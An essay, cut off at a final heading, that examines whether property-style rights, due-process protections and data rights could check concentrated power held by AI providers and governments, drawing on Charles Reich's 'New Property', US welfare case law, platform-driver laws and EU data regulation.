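# Property-style rights to data and compute as a check on concentration of power from AI

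## Property, dependence and concentrated power

Property-style rights to data and compute would give individuals a legally protected claim on what artificial intelligence (AI) runs on or produces. Compute here means the chip capacity that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the power and buildings the chips need. Depending on the proposal, a person might hold rights over data, a set amount of computing time, guaranteed access to a model, or shares in an AI company. Most of these proposals have a political aim as well as an economic one. Their proponents hope that people with secure holdings will be harder to coerce, and that if enough people have them, neither a large AI developer nor a state will be able to rule them by threatening to take away what they need. Earlier writers had the same hope for land ownership.

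A recent case illustrates the threat. On 18 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American payments firm. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* recounts the public complaint of Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, that his staff had lost a basic working tool, along with their conversation histories and the integrations they had built on it. In its notice, which appears in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic cited "signals" that automated systems had detected and staff had then reviewed, but did not say which rule Belo was supposed to have broken. Molina could appeal only through a web form. More than 15 hours after his first post went viral, Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised. Molina attributed the suspensions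 to a false positive. Most of this account rests on his own posts, though he attached both of Anthropic's messages.

Governments can also cut off access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic's other models kept running, and paying subscribers had Fable 5 again before mid-July, so the damage was probably modest for most users.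 Still, a single directive interrupted a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

It is hard to say how often providers cut off people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The total number of bans is a poor guide to how many cases like Belo's there are, because the company does not break bans down by reason and many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers or fraudsters. The number of reversals is more useful, since in each of those cases Anthropic itself decided that the ban should not stand. Reversals amount to roughly one appeal in ten, but they exclude users who were wrongly banned and never appealed.

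### Dependence and concentration

In what follows, dependence means needing something that another party can withdraw at will and that is hard to get elsewhere. Independence is the absence of dependence. A village depends on its only baker if he may refuse to serve anyone he likes. If it had thirty bakers, it would not depend on any one of them, even though each could still refuse. Belo falls somewhere between these cases. It also had access to Google's Gemini, and Molina talked of moving his developers to OpenAI's Codex, but he pointed out that by switching to Gemini the firm would lose its conversation history and the processes it had built around Claude. Much of Belo's dependence came from that history and those processes, and only part from the model itself.

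Dependence can also shape conduct when nobody withdraws anything, because a person who might lose a tool has a reason to avoid annoying its supplier. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid, among other things, using the service for conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". This looks like standard legal language, and Belo's story is evidence against reading it as a threat to critics, since Molina attacked the company loudly and got his accounts back. But a cautious user who reads the clause may well conclude that criticism could put their access at risk and stay quiet, which would leave no record of anyone being punished.

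Power is concentrated when many people depend on a few companies or officials whose decisions they cannot refuse and whom they cannot leave or remove. A landlord has power over a tenant who has nowhere else to go, but power over one tenant is not concentration. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of what concentration in AI means for human rights in the European Union, Marciniak (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when four conditions coincide: the service matters for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the affected person has no effective way to get them reviewed. In his view, the firm then exercises "private governance", because its terms and technical choices work much like public rules for people who had no say in them. In Belo's case, the decision was opaque and the provider was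 hard to replace, but review did exist, and it worked within a day for a customer with an audience.

Concentrated digital power may rest with very few people. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen argues that theories of digital power seldom give systematic attention to oligarchy, although popular and press accounts of "big tech" do describe the few very rich men on top. She uses "oligarchy" to mean extreme concentrations of wealth that their owners use to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. She attributes technology oligarchs' power partly to how they have arranged corporate control and partly to the infrastructural role of their platforms, whose effects millions of people cannot avoid. She adds that these men never had to accept more accountability as their companies grew. Any remedy that relies on a firm to restrain itself may therefore depend on one man's preferences,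 even if they look like company policy.

### Why the inputs lie in few hands

An AI service needs chips, large data centres, training data, a trained model and some route to users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article with figures from about 2023, examines each of these layers. At that time, it reports, Nvidia appeared to hold between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for the graphics processors used in AI. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured them, and only Samsung made comparable chips. The machines that print the smallest circuits came only from the Dutch company ASML and cost up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing, the renting out of processing and storage over the internet. These market shares will have changed since then.

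Marciniak's account of the mechanism has aged less. It describes a loop in which access to compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next round of infrastructure. Firms that can finance infrastructure internally, or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, start with an advantage and then widen it. A company that owns a cloud can also run its own model there, build the model into office software or a search engine, and use the data from that traffic to improve the next version. Its customers adapt their files, security procedures and staff training to its system, which makes leaving expensive. Marciniak also warns against judging competition by the number of brands, because several models on sale may still depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

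Big firms do provide reliable services at a scale that small ones could not, and Marciniak says that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. His review traces mechanisms and does not measure their total effect. Processing power in general is also widely spread. According to Plurality's *Property and Contract*, a chapter on sharing digital assets, personal devices contain several times as many semiconductors as data centres do, and most of them sit idle for most of the day, though the chapter concedes that systematic studies of the idling are scarce. However, large numbers of advanced chips in one place, with the power to run them, are scarce, and a hundred million idle laptops do not amount to a supercomputer.

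Most writers on the problem want to change the firms. The antimonopoly article recommends duties like those governments place on railways and utilities, along with public provision and cooperatives. It says freely published models are unlikely to be enough while a few firms control chips and cloud computing. Property-style rights are instead meant to strengthen the position of the people who deal with the firms, while leaving the firms roughly as they are.

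### What makes a right a property right

A property right is a legally protected claim to use a thing, exclude others from it and usually transfer it, and it binds everyone, not only a contract partner. Lawyers often call it a bundle of rights, because an owner can hand over some and keep the rest. Plurality uses an older list with Latin names. Someone with *usus* may use a thing, someone with *fructus* may keep what it earns, and someone with *abusus* may change it or get rid of it. A tenant normally has only *usus*, while the landlord keeps the other two. A corporation lets employees use its machinery, allows only senior managers to sell it, and reserves the profits for shareholders. The Latin list omits the right to exclude, which matters a good deal to questions of power because a right to use a field is worth little if someone else may fence it off.

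This bundle of rights is hard to split for data because, as Plurality points out, the simplest ways of letting someone use data also let that person copy them, pass them on and profit from them.

Several other legal positions resemble property but protect people differently. A contract claim holds against the other party to the contract. If a warehouse goes bankrupt, a farmer whose own marked sacks are in the building can normally take them away, while a farmer with only a contract claim to grain has to queue with the other creditors. An entitlement is a benefit, such as an unemployment payment, that the law says a person must receive if they meet stated conditions. An official cannot refuse a claimant who qualifies, but a legislature can usually rewrite the conditions. A regulatory duty falls on the provider. If the law obliges an electricity company to connect every household in its area,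 each household benefits greatly, but it may have to rely on a regulator to enforce the duty, and it can neither sell its access to someone else nor stop the regulator from relaxing the rule.

Even among things a person plainly owns, the law's protection varies. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the standard classification in 1972, in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, nobody may take the thing without the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts; a private buyer who wants a house must persuade its owner. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage the thing and pay what a court or other public body decides it was worth. This is how a government acquires a house that stands in the way of a new road. Under a rule of inalienability, even a willing holder may not sell, which is the position of a citizen with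 a vote. (Calabresi and Melamed use "entitlement" for whatever interest the law protects in any of these ways, which is broader than the sense given above.)

The classification is useful because it distinguishes having a right from being able to refuse. Under a liability rule, the owner is compensated but cannot refuse. That may be enough if she wants income from the holding. It helps her much less if she wants to be able to say no to a powerful company, because a company with enough cash can pay the compensation and override her objection. Inalienability stops a poor holder from selling under pressure, but it also stops her from raising money on the holding when she needs it.

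### Land and independence

The classic arguments that property makes people politically free are about land. James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), held that whoever owned the land would eventually control the government, because men who depend on another for land and food must follow him. He proposed an agrarian law to keep large estates from growing past a fixed value. Thomas Jefferson took up the idea in America. "Dependence begets subservience and venality", he wrote in his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, and his 1776 draft constitution for Virginia would have given fifty acres to adults who lacked them. Both men left many people out. Harrington denied servants citizenship for as long as they remained servants, because he thought people who did not live on their own means could not be free. English common law gave husbands control of their wives' land. Jefferson held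 hundreds of people in slavery, and the acres that settlers expected to farm came largely from Native nations. The independence of freeholders therefore often rested on the dependence of others. Secure land may still have protected those who had it, but an account of any new form of property has to cover who will be left without it.

### Four tests for a holding

The four working tests below were devised to compare whether very different holdings make their owners independent, as no statute or established doctrine provides a single measure. In these tests, the grantor is the state or company that issues a holding and might take it back.

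- **Security:** the grantor cannot withdraw the holding or empty it of value at will.
- **Usability:** the holding works without the continuing cooperation of the party it is meant to check.
- **Sufficiency:** the holding is large enough to change what its owner can refuse or do.
- **Persistence:** the holdings stay widely spread and keep their worth over time.

A farmer who owns her land without a mortgage has good security. Her former landlord cannot evict her, and a court will back her if he tries. The state can still take a strip for a road, but it has to follow a procedure and, in most legal systems, pay. Usability is less certain. She needs nobody's permission to work the soil, but if the old landlord owns the only mill in the valley, or the stream above her fields, she will have to stay on good terms with him. Sufficiency depends on acreage. Half an acre of beans improves a family's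 diet, but with forty good acres the family may not have to accept whatever wage is on offer.

Widespread ownership of farmland has often not lasted. After a run of bad harvests, small owners sell to whoever has cash, and within a generation or two a county of freeholders can become a county of tenants without anyone breaking the law. Harrington's limit on estates was meant to prevent this. The right to sell gives land much of its value to its owner, but it also allows ownership to become concentrated again.

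A freelance translator who pays each month for Claude under Anthropic's consumer terms holds a revocable licence, which gives her permission to use the service but no title or other interest in it. Unless a separate agreement provides otherwise, Anthropic may suspend or discontinue her access "at any time without notice", although it undertakes to try to give reasonable notice when it retires a service. It disclaims liability for doing so, and caps its total liability for any claim at $100 or her last six months of fees, whichever is greater. Consumer law in some countries may override part of this. As written, however, the terms protect her less than Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule would, because that rule requires whoever takes something to pay what it was worth.

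The licence fails the usability test almost by definition, since every answer comes from machines that the provider controls. If she is cut off, she still has the work already done. Under the terms, she keeps whatever rights she has in the text she submits and receives Anthropic's rights, if any, in what the model returns. The licence does better on sufficiency. With the model's help she may be able to take on enough work to turn down a badly paid job at an agency, which would make her more independent of the agency but dependent on Anthropic. On persistence, such licences are far more widely held than land ever was, but how long they keep their value depends on the provider's plans. Anthropic may change features and capacity limits over time, and may raise the subscription price from the next renewal with 30 days' notice.

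Lawmakers could fix insecure access more directly than the other failings, because the fix needs no new hardware. A statute could require notice, reasons and a hearing before a provider or an official withdraws access. In June, Anthropic asked for something close to this on its own behalf, writing that governments should block unsafe models only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The lawyer Charles Reich had made a similar demand in 1964 for people whose livelihoods depended on state licences and benefits.

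## Reich's argument for treating public benefits as property

Charles Reich's argument grew out of the case of Edward Barsky, a surgeon who had chaired a committee that helped refugees from Franco's Spain. In 1946 the House Committee on Un-American Activities demanded the group's financial records, and Barsky served six months in jail for contempt of Congress after refusing to produce them. New York State then suspended his medical licence for six months, although nobody had offered evidence that he was a bad doctor. The US Supreme Court let the suspension stand in 1954. Reich was a clerk to Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, and Resnik (2020) recounts in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, her tribute to Reich, that the case distressed both men. In *The New Property*, Reich (1964) argued that more and more Americans were in Barsky's position because they lived on something that the state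 had given them and could take back.

### Wealth that the state can take back

Reich started from the scale of what government handed out, which he called "largess". This included pensions and welfare payments, public jobs, licences to practise a trade, contracts, subsidies, and the use of public land and airwaves. In 1961 Americans' personal income came to about $416 billion, and government at all levels spent about $165 billion. The second figure is not a share of the first, but it gives an idea of the proportions. He estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of the labour force drew its main income from government, counting the defence industries. Some of this wealth cost the state almost nothing to create. New York City had issued no new transferable taxi medallions, the permits to run a cab, since 1937, so a medallion that had originally cost very little sold for more than $20,000. People also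 could not easily decline to take part, since the taxes that paid for Social Security came out of money they might otherwise have saved.

Courts allowed government to attach conditions to public benefits and to take them back. They reasoned that a state that need not give a benefit may give it on whatever terms it likes. The state had to pay for land it took, but if it took back a man's television licence to free the channel for another town, it owed him nothing. Officials could also get their way without formal power. Reich tells of a New York television channel whose owner wanted to sell to the highest bidder. The Federal Communications Commission preferred an educational group, but Congress had forbidden it to choose between buyers. The commission let the owner fear a long and costly investigation, and he sold to the educational group, which had bid the least. (Reich's source is an unpublished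 paper.) In another case, an airline pilot with twelve years' experience appealed against a 60-day suspension for a minor violation. The Civil Aeronautics Board responded by investigating his entire career, then revoked all his certificates for at least a year.

People who know that this can happen will try to avoid displeasing the officials concerned, and Reich thought that this caution gave government more power than any statute did. He admired people who resisted, such as George Anastaplo, who passed the Illinois bar examination in 1950 and then wrote on his application form, almost word for word from the Declaration of Independence, that the people may abolish a government that destroys their rights. The examiners asked whether he was a Communist, he refused on principle to answer, and they never admitted him. Resisting was harder for welfare recipients. Investigators in Chicago searched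 mothers' homes after midnight, looking for men whose presence might end the family's payments. Reich's evidence comes mostly from court cases and newspaper reports, which establish that officials could do these things, but he had no way of counting how often they did.

Reich gave most weight to *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor, an immigrant, and his employers paid into Social Security from 1936 until he qualified for a pension in 1955. He had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. Congress later made past membership a ground for deportation, and then ended pensions for people deported on that ground. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and soon stopped his payments. The Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. It held that he had no "accrued property right" in the pension, since Congress had reserved the power to "alter, amend or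 repeal" any part of the Act, and that courts should interfere only if a change had no rational justification. Reich could think of no benefit more clearly earned. He argued that if the state could withdraw even this one over a lawful act twenty years old, Americans held their new wealth much as a vassal held land from his lord.

Property had once protected people from state power. An owner does not have to explain what he does on his own land, but an official who wants to stop him has to give a reason and show his authority. Reich wanted government largess to provide the protection that land and savings had provided before. He did not want to return to an economy of small owners, which he thought would only hand power to large corporations. To the objection that the state may set the terms of whatever it gives away, Reich answered that much American land also began as a gift from the state.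 The Homestead Act of 1862, for example, gave farms to settlers on conditions that included loyalty to the United States, but officials do not review farmers' opinions every few years to decide whether they may keep their land. In his view, the state's control over a holding should depend on the holding's purpose.

### The safeguards he proposed

Reich's first safeguard was that government should not be able to "buy up" constitutional rights. It could not attach a condition to a benefit unless it could also impose that condition on people who did not receive the benefit. The Supreme Court had just taken a step in this direction in *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), when it stopped South Carolina from denying unemployment pay to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays.

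Reich also wanted to limit what officials could consider. A surgeon's licence, for example, should not depend on his politics, which have no bearing on whether he can set a bone. Reich argued that legislatures should give agencies rules with clear limits and should not ask one agency to enforce conflicting policies. Nor should they hand policy-making to professional associations, which tend to use it against unpopular members. He admitted that the Constitution required little of this and that legislatures would mostly have to restrain themselves.

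Reich was more specific about procedure. He argued that before an agency refused or revoked a benefit, it should tell the person why and let them contest the reasons at a hearing. The agency should base its decision on a written record that a court could review. The official who brought a charge should not also judge it. If losing the benefit amounted to a punishment, the standard should be higher still. An agency should not decide for itself that someone had committed a crime, least of all after a court had acquitted them.

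Reich thought all this would still fall far short. He argued that the benefits most closely tied to a person's livelihood and standing should eventually "vest", meaning that the holder would keep them unless the state could show strong grounds for taking them away. A doctor who broke a rule would normally pay a fine and keep her licence. If the public interest required the state to revoke the licence of someone who had done nothing wrong, the state should perhaps pay compensation, which would put the licence under what Calabresi and Melamed later called a liability rule. Reich thought such rights were most urgently needed for unemployment pay, public assistance and old-age insurance, but he did not say how large the payments should be. A secure benefit could therefore meet most of his legal conditions and still be too small to make anyone independent.

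### What the courts took from it

In the US Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York challenged the practice of stopping payments before holding a full hearing. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, cited Reich and said that it might be realistic to regard welfare "as more like 'property' than a 'gratuity'". The Constitution forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law", so treating welfare as a kind of property gave recipients the right to a fair procedure. The ruling required the state to give notice with reasons and hold a hearing before stopping payments. Recipients could speak in person and confront adverse witnesses, and an impartial official had to decide on the evidence presented and explain the decision. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to provide one. Black,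 who had defended Barsky's licence, dissented because he did not accept that a promised payment of charity was the recipient's property.

Two years later, in *Board of Regents v. Roth*, the Court settled who could claim such a hearing. David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract, which the university declined to renew without saying why. The Court held that the university owed him no hearing. To have property in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and that claim has to come from a statute, a contract or some similar source outside the Constitution. Neither Roth's contract nor Wisconsin law had promised him a second year. Under this rule, a family can demand a hearing if it loses a payment that a statute guarantees to every family below a certain income, but not if the statute merely allows officials to help families as they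 see fit. Constitutional protection is therefore weakest where officials have the widest discretion, which is the situation that worried Reich most.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) then reduced how much procedure people could expect. Officials had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough. It reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a person who wrongly lost them might have savings or a working relative, and could otherwise apply for welfare. Brennan noted in his dissent that Eldridge's family had lost its home and furniture and was sleeping in one bed. Resnik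 points out that the Court had no data with which to measure any of the things it weighed, even though its test looks precise.

A case from the Chicago report that Reich quoted helps show that a hearing can protect a recipient from a factual mistake but not from the rule itself. An investigator found a man's suit in a mother's closet, and the department stopped her payments on the assumption that the owner lived with her and should be supporting the family. In fact he visited at weekends, and the department already knew about him. At a hearing before the cut-off, she could have made the investigator explain his inference, and she would probably have kept her payments. But if the rule had been that a mother loses her payments if any man visits at weekends, she would have lost them even after a fair hearing, because he did visit then.

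A legislature can change the rule at any time. In 1981 Congress lowered a deduction used to calculate food stamps, which reduced or ended the benefit for many working households. Recipients in Massachusetts complained that the notice they received was too vague to let them check their cases. In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) the Supreme Court ruled against them, reasoning that Congress had changed the entitlement itself and that the legislative process provided all the process they were due. In 1996 Congress abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the federal programme at issue in *Goldberg*. It replaced the programme with grants to the states, put a five-year limit on most federally funded assistance, and wrote into the statute that the new scheme entitles no individual or family to help.

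By the four tests introduced earlier, a public pension is only partly secure, because the legislature can withdraw it at will even though a clerk cannot. It does well on usability, since pensioners can spend the money in any shop without anyone's permission. Whether it is sufficient depends on the amount, which the legislature also sets. It is more persistent than land in one respect, because nobody can sell a Social Security entitlement, so a bad year cannot force thousands of people to sell their pensions to one rich neighbour.

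### Stronger rights and their price

Super (2013), in *A New New Property*, concludes that the revolution in procedure failed to give people on public assistance the security that landowners enjoy. He writes that procedural rights have been largely ineffectual, especially for people on low incomes, and that the powerlessness Reich predicted for society at large has fallen on one part of it. Among other remedies, he proposes that courts treat subsistence benefits as property under the Takings Clause, the part of the Constitution that makes government pay for what it takes. Unlike *Goldberg*, this would constrain the legislature. For cash benefits, however, a duty to compensate comes close to a ban on cuts, because if Congress cancelled a payment of $500 a month, it would owe the recipient roughly $500 a month.

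In *Beyond the New Property* (1990), Reich called the procedural approach a failure after twenty years' trial. He now argued that the due process clause gives everyone a right to minimum subsistence, along with housing, education, employment, health insurance and more. He insisted that the recipient must own the benefit, because an official who decides whether someone eats will end up supervising how that person lives, however kind the official may be. He gave the example of Wisconsin, which was cutting welfare to families whose children missed school without an excuse. His constitutional argument was that modern government helps run an economy in which people can no longer support themselves from the land, so it shares responsibility when that economy leaves someone with nothing. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court had recently taken the opposite view, that the clause does not require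 government to provide anything. American courts have not moved towards his position since.

There are good reasons to hesitate before making benefits this secure. In *Flemming* the Court defended Congress's power to adjust Social Security as conditions change, and even someone who deplores what Congress did to Nestor can agree that a pension scheme may one day need to pay out less. Vested benefits would commit future taxpayers to the choices of past legislatures, and a payment to every resident, such as Alaska's yearly dividend, would be about as hard to reduce as a bond. Peñalver (2014) raises a related difficulty in *Property, Power, and Freedom*. Reich saw property as protection against the majority, but taxpayers own property too, and rights strong enough to protect a pension from the legislature may also protect the income it would have to tax to pay for that pension. Reich could answer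 that a general tax doesn't threaten anyone's independence the way a hostile licensing board does. That seems right to me for ordinary taxes, but it doesn't give a legislature a reason to create a benefit in the first place.

Strong rights also favour people who already hold something. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed in an obituary that Reich made it easier to sue over a lost licence but did nothing to free people from needing one. Milton Friedman had proposed in 1962 to abolish occupational licensing altogether. If courts had protected the full market value of taxi medallions, for example, a city that wanted more cabs would have had to compensate existing owners for the competition. American courts generally refused to protect medallions to that extent. After Chicago let ride-hailing companies operate under easier terms, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a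 medallion gives its owner the right to run a taxi but no right to be free of competition. This outcome helped passengers and new drivers but was very hard on cab drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy a medallion.

### When the grantor is a company

The ride-hailing companies also created a kind of dependence that Reich had barely discussed. Near the end of his 1964 article, he mentioned that private franchises and access to privately supplied services might need safeguards one day. Peñalver thinks this was far too little, because most people who depend on someone else for their living depend on an employer. He also doubts that property works chiefly as a defence against the state. Owners call the police when someone invades their land, so property is primarily a power to summon the state against other private parties. It restrains the state only when the state is willing to obey its own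 rules. This is a fair correction, but one branch of government can restrain another. In *Goldberg* a court restrained a welfare department, so the recipients needed only one branch on their side.

Due process gives no such help against a company, because it binds only the state. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company in Pennsylvania had cut off Catherine Jackson's supply without a hearing. The state regulated the company closely, and customers had few alternatives, but the Supreme Court held that the disconnection was not an act of the state, so due process did not apply. It did apply four years later in *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft*, because the city of Memphis owned the utility, and the Court required the utility to tell customers, before disconnecting them, how they could dispute a bill.

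Reich conceded the point in 1990 and tried to get around it with a thought experiment in which mergers continue until a single corporation is the only employer and the only supplier of everything, and it shuts some people out. He thought a court would surely hold the state responsible for allowing such a monopoly. On a scale from one (the economy of 1789) to ten (this monopoly), he placed the America of 1990 much closer to ten. The evidence for that placement is weak. Peñalver reports that about one American worker in twenty had a job with one of the ten largest employers in the mid-1960s, and that the share had fallen by almost half by 2000. Courts have not adopted Reich's theory, and a customer who relied on it today would almost certainly lose.

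Legislatures can protect interests that constitutional law does not. Reich observed that a car dealer's franchise from the manufacturer may be worth more to the dealer than his building and his stock of cars. Congress had already passed a law in 1956 that lets dealers sue a manufacturer for ending a franchise in bad faith, and many states now require good cause. Dealers were organised and had supporters in every congressional district. Ride-hailing drivers have found it harder to win similar protection.

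A driver for Uber or Lyft in New York City needs both a licence from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission and an account with the company. In *Hecht v. Monaghan* (1954), which Reich discussed, a New York cab driver lost his licence after a police captain tried him and found him guilty of withholding a passenger's change. The state's highest court held that the procedure violated due process. That precedent doesn't help a driver today if the company closes, or "deactivates", his account. He may have bought his car on credit to drive for the company, and his licence is worth much less without an account.

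If a passenger reports that a driver smelled of alcohol and the company deactivates him overnight, the driver needs to know which trip the complaint was about so that he can produce his dashcam recording or another passenger's testimony. He also needs someone outside the company to decide the case under a rule that defines sufficient cause. A 2022 Washington State law provides much of this. It gives drivers a representative and requires the company to explain its decision and share the information behind it. If the two sides cannot settle, a panel that includes a neutral outsider applies a just-cause standard and can award back pay. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker must receive written reasons and can ask for a review. This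 is weaker than the Washington procedure because the company reviews its own decision, although the worker can still go to court.

Neither law protects drivers as fully as *Goldberg* protected welfare recipients, whose payments continued until the hearing. The difference is reasonable, because a company needs to be able to suspend a driver before the hearing in case the complaint is true and other passengers are at risk. But a suspended driver still has to make his car payments, and back pay three months later may arrive after the lender has taken the car. A fast hearing, within days, would probably help him more than an elaborate one.

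Companies can also end access for everyone at once, which resembles repeal. In May 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft stopped operating in the city for about a year. A just-cause hearing would not have helped the drivers who lost access, because nobody had accused them of anything.

### What an AI customer would need

The customers of an AI company are in roughly the same position as the drivers were before such laws. A subscription that Anthropic can end "at any time" gives its holder about as much claim to next month's access as Roth had to a second year of teaching. A right to a hearing would therefore achieve little by itself, because the adjudicator would find that the terms allow the company to end the subscription. A statute would first have to list the permitted grounds, such as non-payment, illegal use or a real security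 risk. Reich's demand for relevance would apply to that list. If it left out "reputational harms", a customer could criticise the company in public without worrying about losing her account.

Under rules like Washington's, Belo would have learned which rule it had supposedly broken and what the evidence was, and someone outside Anthropic could have ordered the company to restore access and pay for the lost working time. Providers can reasonably object to explaining everything, since a fraudster who learns which signal gave him away will avoid it next time. An independent reviewer could see the full evidence in confidence and give the customer a summary. As with drivers, the provider would need to be able to suspend an account immediately when it suspects serious misuse.

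Cost is a bigger problem for AI companies than it was for welfare departments, because AI companies close so many accounts. If each of the 398,000 appeals Anthropic receives in six months took an hour, and an adjudicator could hear 900 in that time, the company would need about 440 adjudicators. Anthropic could afford them, but a small competitor with a similar volume of spam probably could not. A rule meant to check large firms would then help protect them from new rivals. A sensible statute might give everyone whose account is closed the reasons for the closure and a human review, and reserve the outside hearing for customers who can show they earn their living with the service.

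A contract could contain all of these terms, and a large bank may well be able to negotiate them. A freelance translator has to accept whatever the provider has written, and at the next renewal the provider can write something else. For her the protection has to come from a statute that providers cannot ask customers to waive. If a government offered AI access itself, under a law stating who qualifies, she would have due process rights against a wrongful cut-off, though the legislature could still end the scheme for everyone. (A government order that makes a private company withdraw a model is an act of the state as well, and a constitutional challenge at least becomes possible.)

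Even the best statute of this kind would leave the provider free to raise prices or retire an unprofitable model, much as Uber and Lyft were free to leave Austin. A legislature could require long notice, but it could hardly force a company to run such a model forever. It could do more about the conversation histories that Belo lost with its accounts, because a provider can give the customer a copy on the day it closes an account, and the customer can take that copy to a competitor.

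## Individual rights over data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives many people a right to a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, in a format that a competitor's software can read. The freelance translator could use this right to move her conversation history to another provider. Belo could not use it to get the copy it needed, because the GDPR protects people and not companies.

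People use "data rights" to mean several quite different things. An author may mean the copyright in her books. A privacy campaigner usually means the right to see, correct or delete what a company holds about someone. Some economists want the law to make personal data the property of the person it describes, and others would treat producing data as labour and pay people for it. The first two kinds of right exist in law, while the last two remain almost entirely proposals.

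### Copyright and control rights

Copyright comes closest to ordinary property. Its holder can sell it, license it or leave it to her children, and it binds people she has never dealt with. However, it protects expression, not the facts expressed. The translator may hold copyright in a preface she wrote, but not in the record of what she bought last week or how long she looked at a page. Even where people hold copyright, as in their own posts and photographs, they have usually given the platform a broad licence by accepting its terms.

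The GDPR covers much more of this everyday material but gives people weaker powers over it. A person may see her data, correct mistakes and take away a copy of what she provided, but not of what the company has inferred about her. She may also have data erased in some situations, for instance when she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. That last condition matters because the GDPR allows grounds other than consent. In May 2025 Meta began to train its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of European adults without asking for their consent, relying instead on its "legitimate interests". Users who didn't want their posts used had to object. A court in Cologne refused to stop the training.

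The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds rights over data from connected products such as cars, tractors and thermostats. The user, who can be a company, may obtain the data and have the manufacturer send it to someone else, such as an independent mechanic. The largest platforms, which EU law calls "gatekeepers", may not receive data this way, and a recipient may not use the data to build a competing product. The manufacturer also needs a contract with the user before it may use the product's non-personal data, although most buyers will presumably accept the manufacturer's standard terms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, including one that would make it easier for manufacturers to refuse requests in order to protect trade secrets.

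The GDPR's control rights are fairly secure. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so ordinary legislation cannot abolish that protection, and companies cannot make customers sign it away. The rights also persist, since nobody can buy them up. They are hard to use, however, because they depend on the cooperation of the company they are meant to check. The translator cannot see whether a provider has deleted her files the way a farmer can see whether a neighbour has moved a fence, so she has to take the provider's word for it. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues observe in *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) that regulators often need audit access and technical expertise to find out, and that many struggle to maintain either. The rights are also not sufficient. A portable history makes people more independent by making it easier to leave a provider, but it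 does not let them demand payment or refuse when a company trains a model on their data.

### Ownership and data wages

Owning personal data would let a person refuse access to it or sell access on her own terms. Neither the EU nor the United States has created a general right to own personal data. There are small exceptions, such as an Alaska statute that makes a DNA sample and the results of its analysis the property of the person tested.

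The idea of paying people for data as labour comes mainly from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who proposed it in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl developed it in *Radical Markets* (2018). *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which Lanier and Weyl co-wrote, argues that companies treat data as capital they created by observing people, although those people did much of the work of producing it. Users get free services in return, but they can't negotiate because a few large platforms do most of the buying, which economists call a monopsony. If a valley has one sawmill, the owner can pay little for timber, and some people who would have cut more trees at a fair price don't. On this view, platforms pay too little for data and so get less of it, and of lower quality, than they would if they paid.

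*Should we treat data as labor?*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Lanier and Weyl, proposes remedies that include competition, a "minimum data wage" and data unions that could call a strike. Supporters of the proposal also hope that, if AI replaces many jobs, producing data will provide income and some of the respect that people get from work.

Many people find it odd to call generating data work. Jonker (2024) argues in *Is Data Labor?* that this is because they associate work with effort and necessity, and tagging a friend in a photograph involves little of either. He thinks the comparison holds better if one asks why labour needs special laws. Workers usually bargain from a weaker position than employers, and users do too, because leaving a social network means leaving their friends and leaving an email provider means moving years of messages. This supports giving users some of the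 protections that workers have, but it doesn't show that their data are worth much.

Some people do earn wages for making data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that Mercor, a company that pays experts to write training material for AI laboratories, has annual recurring revenue of $450 million. A laboratory that needs a tax lawyer's worked answers has to persuade a tax lawyer to write them, whereas the translator generates a record of her clicks without anyone having to persuade her.

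### The economic case for ownership

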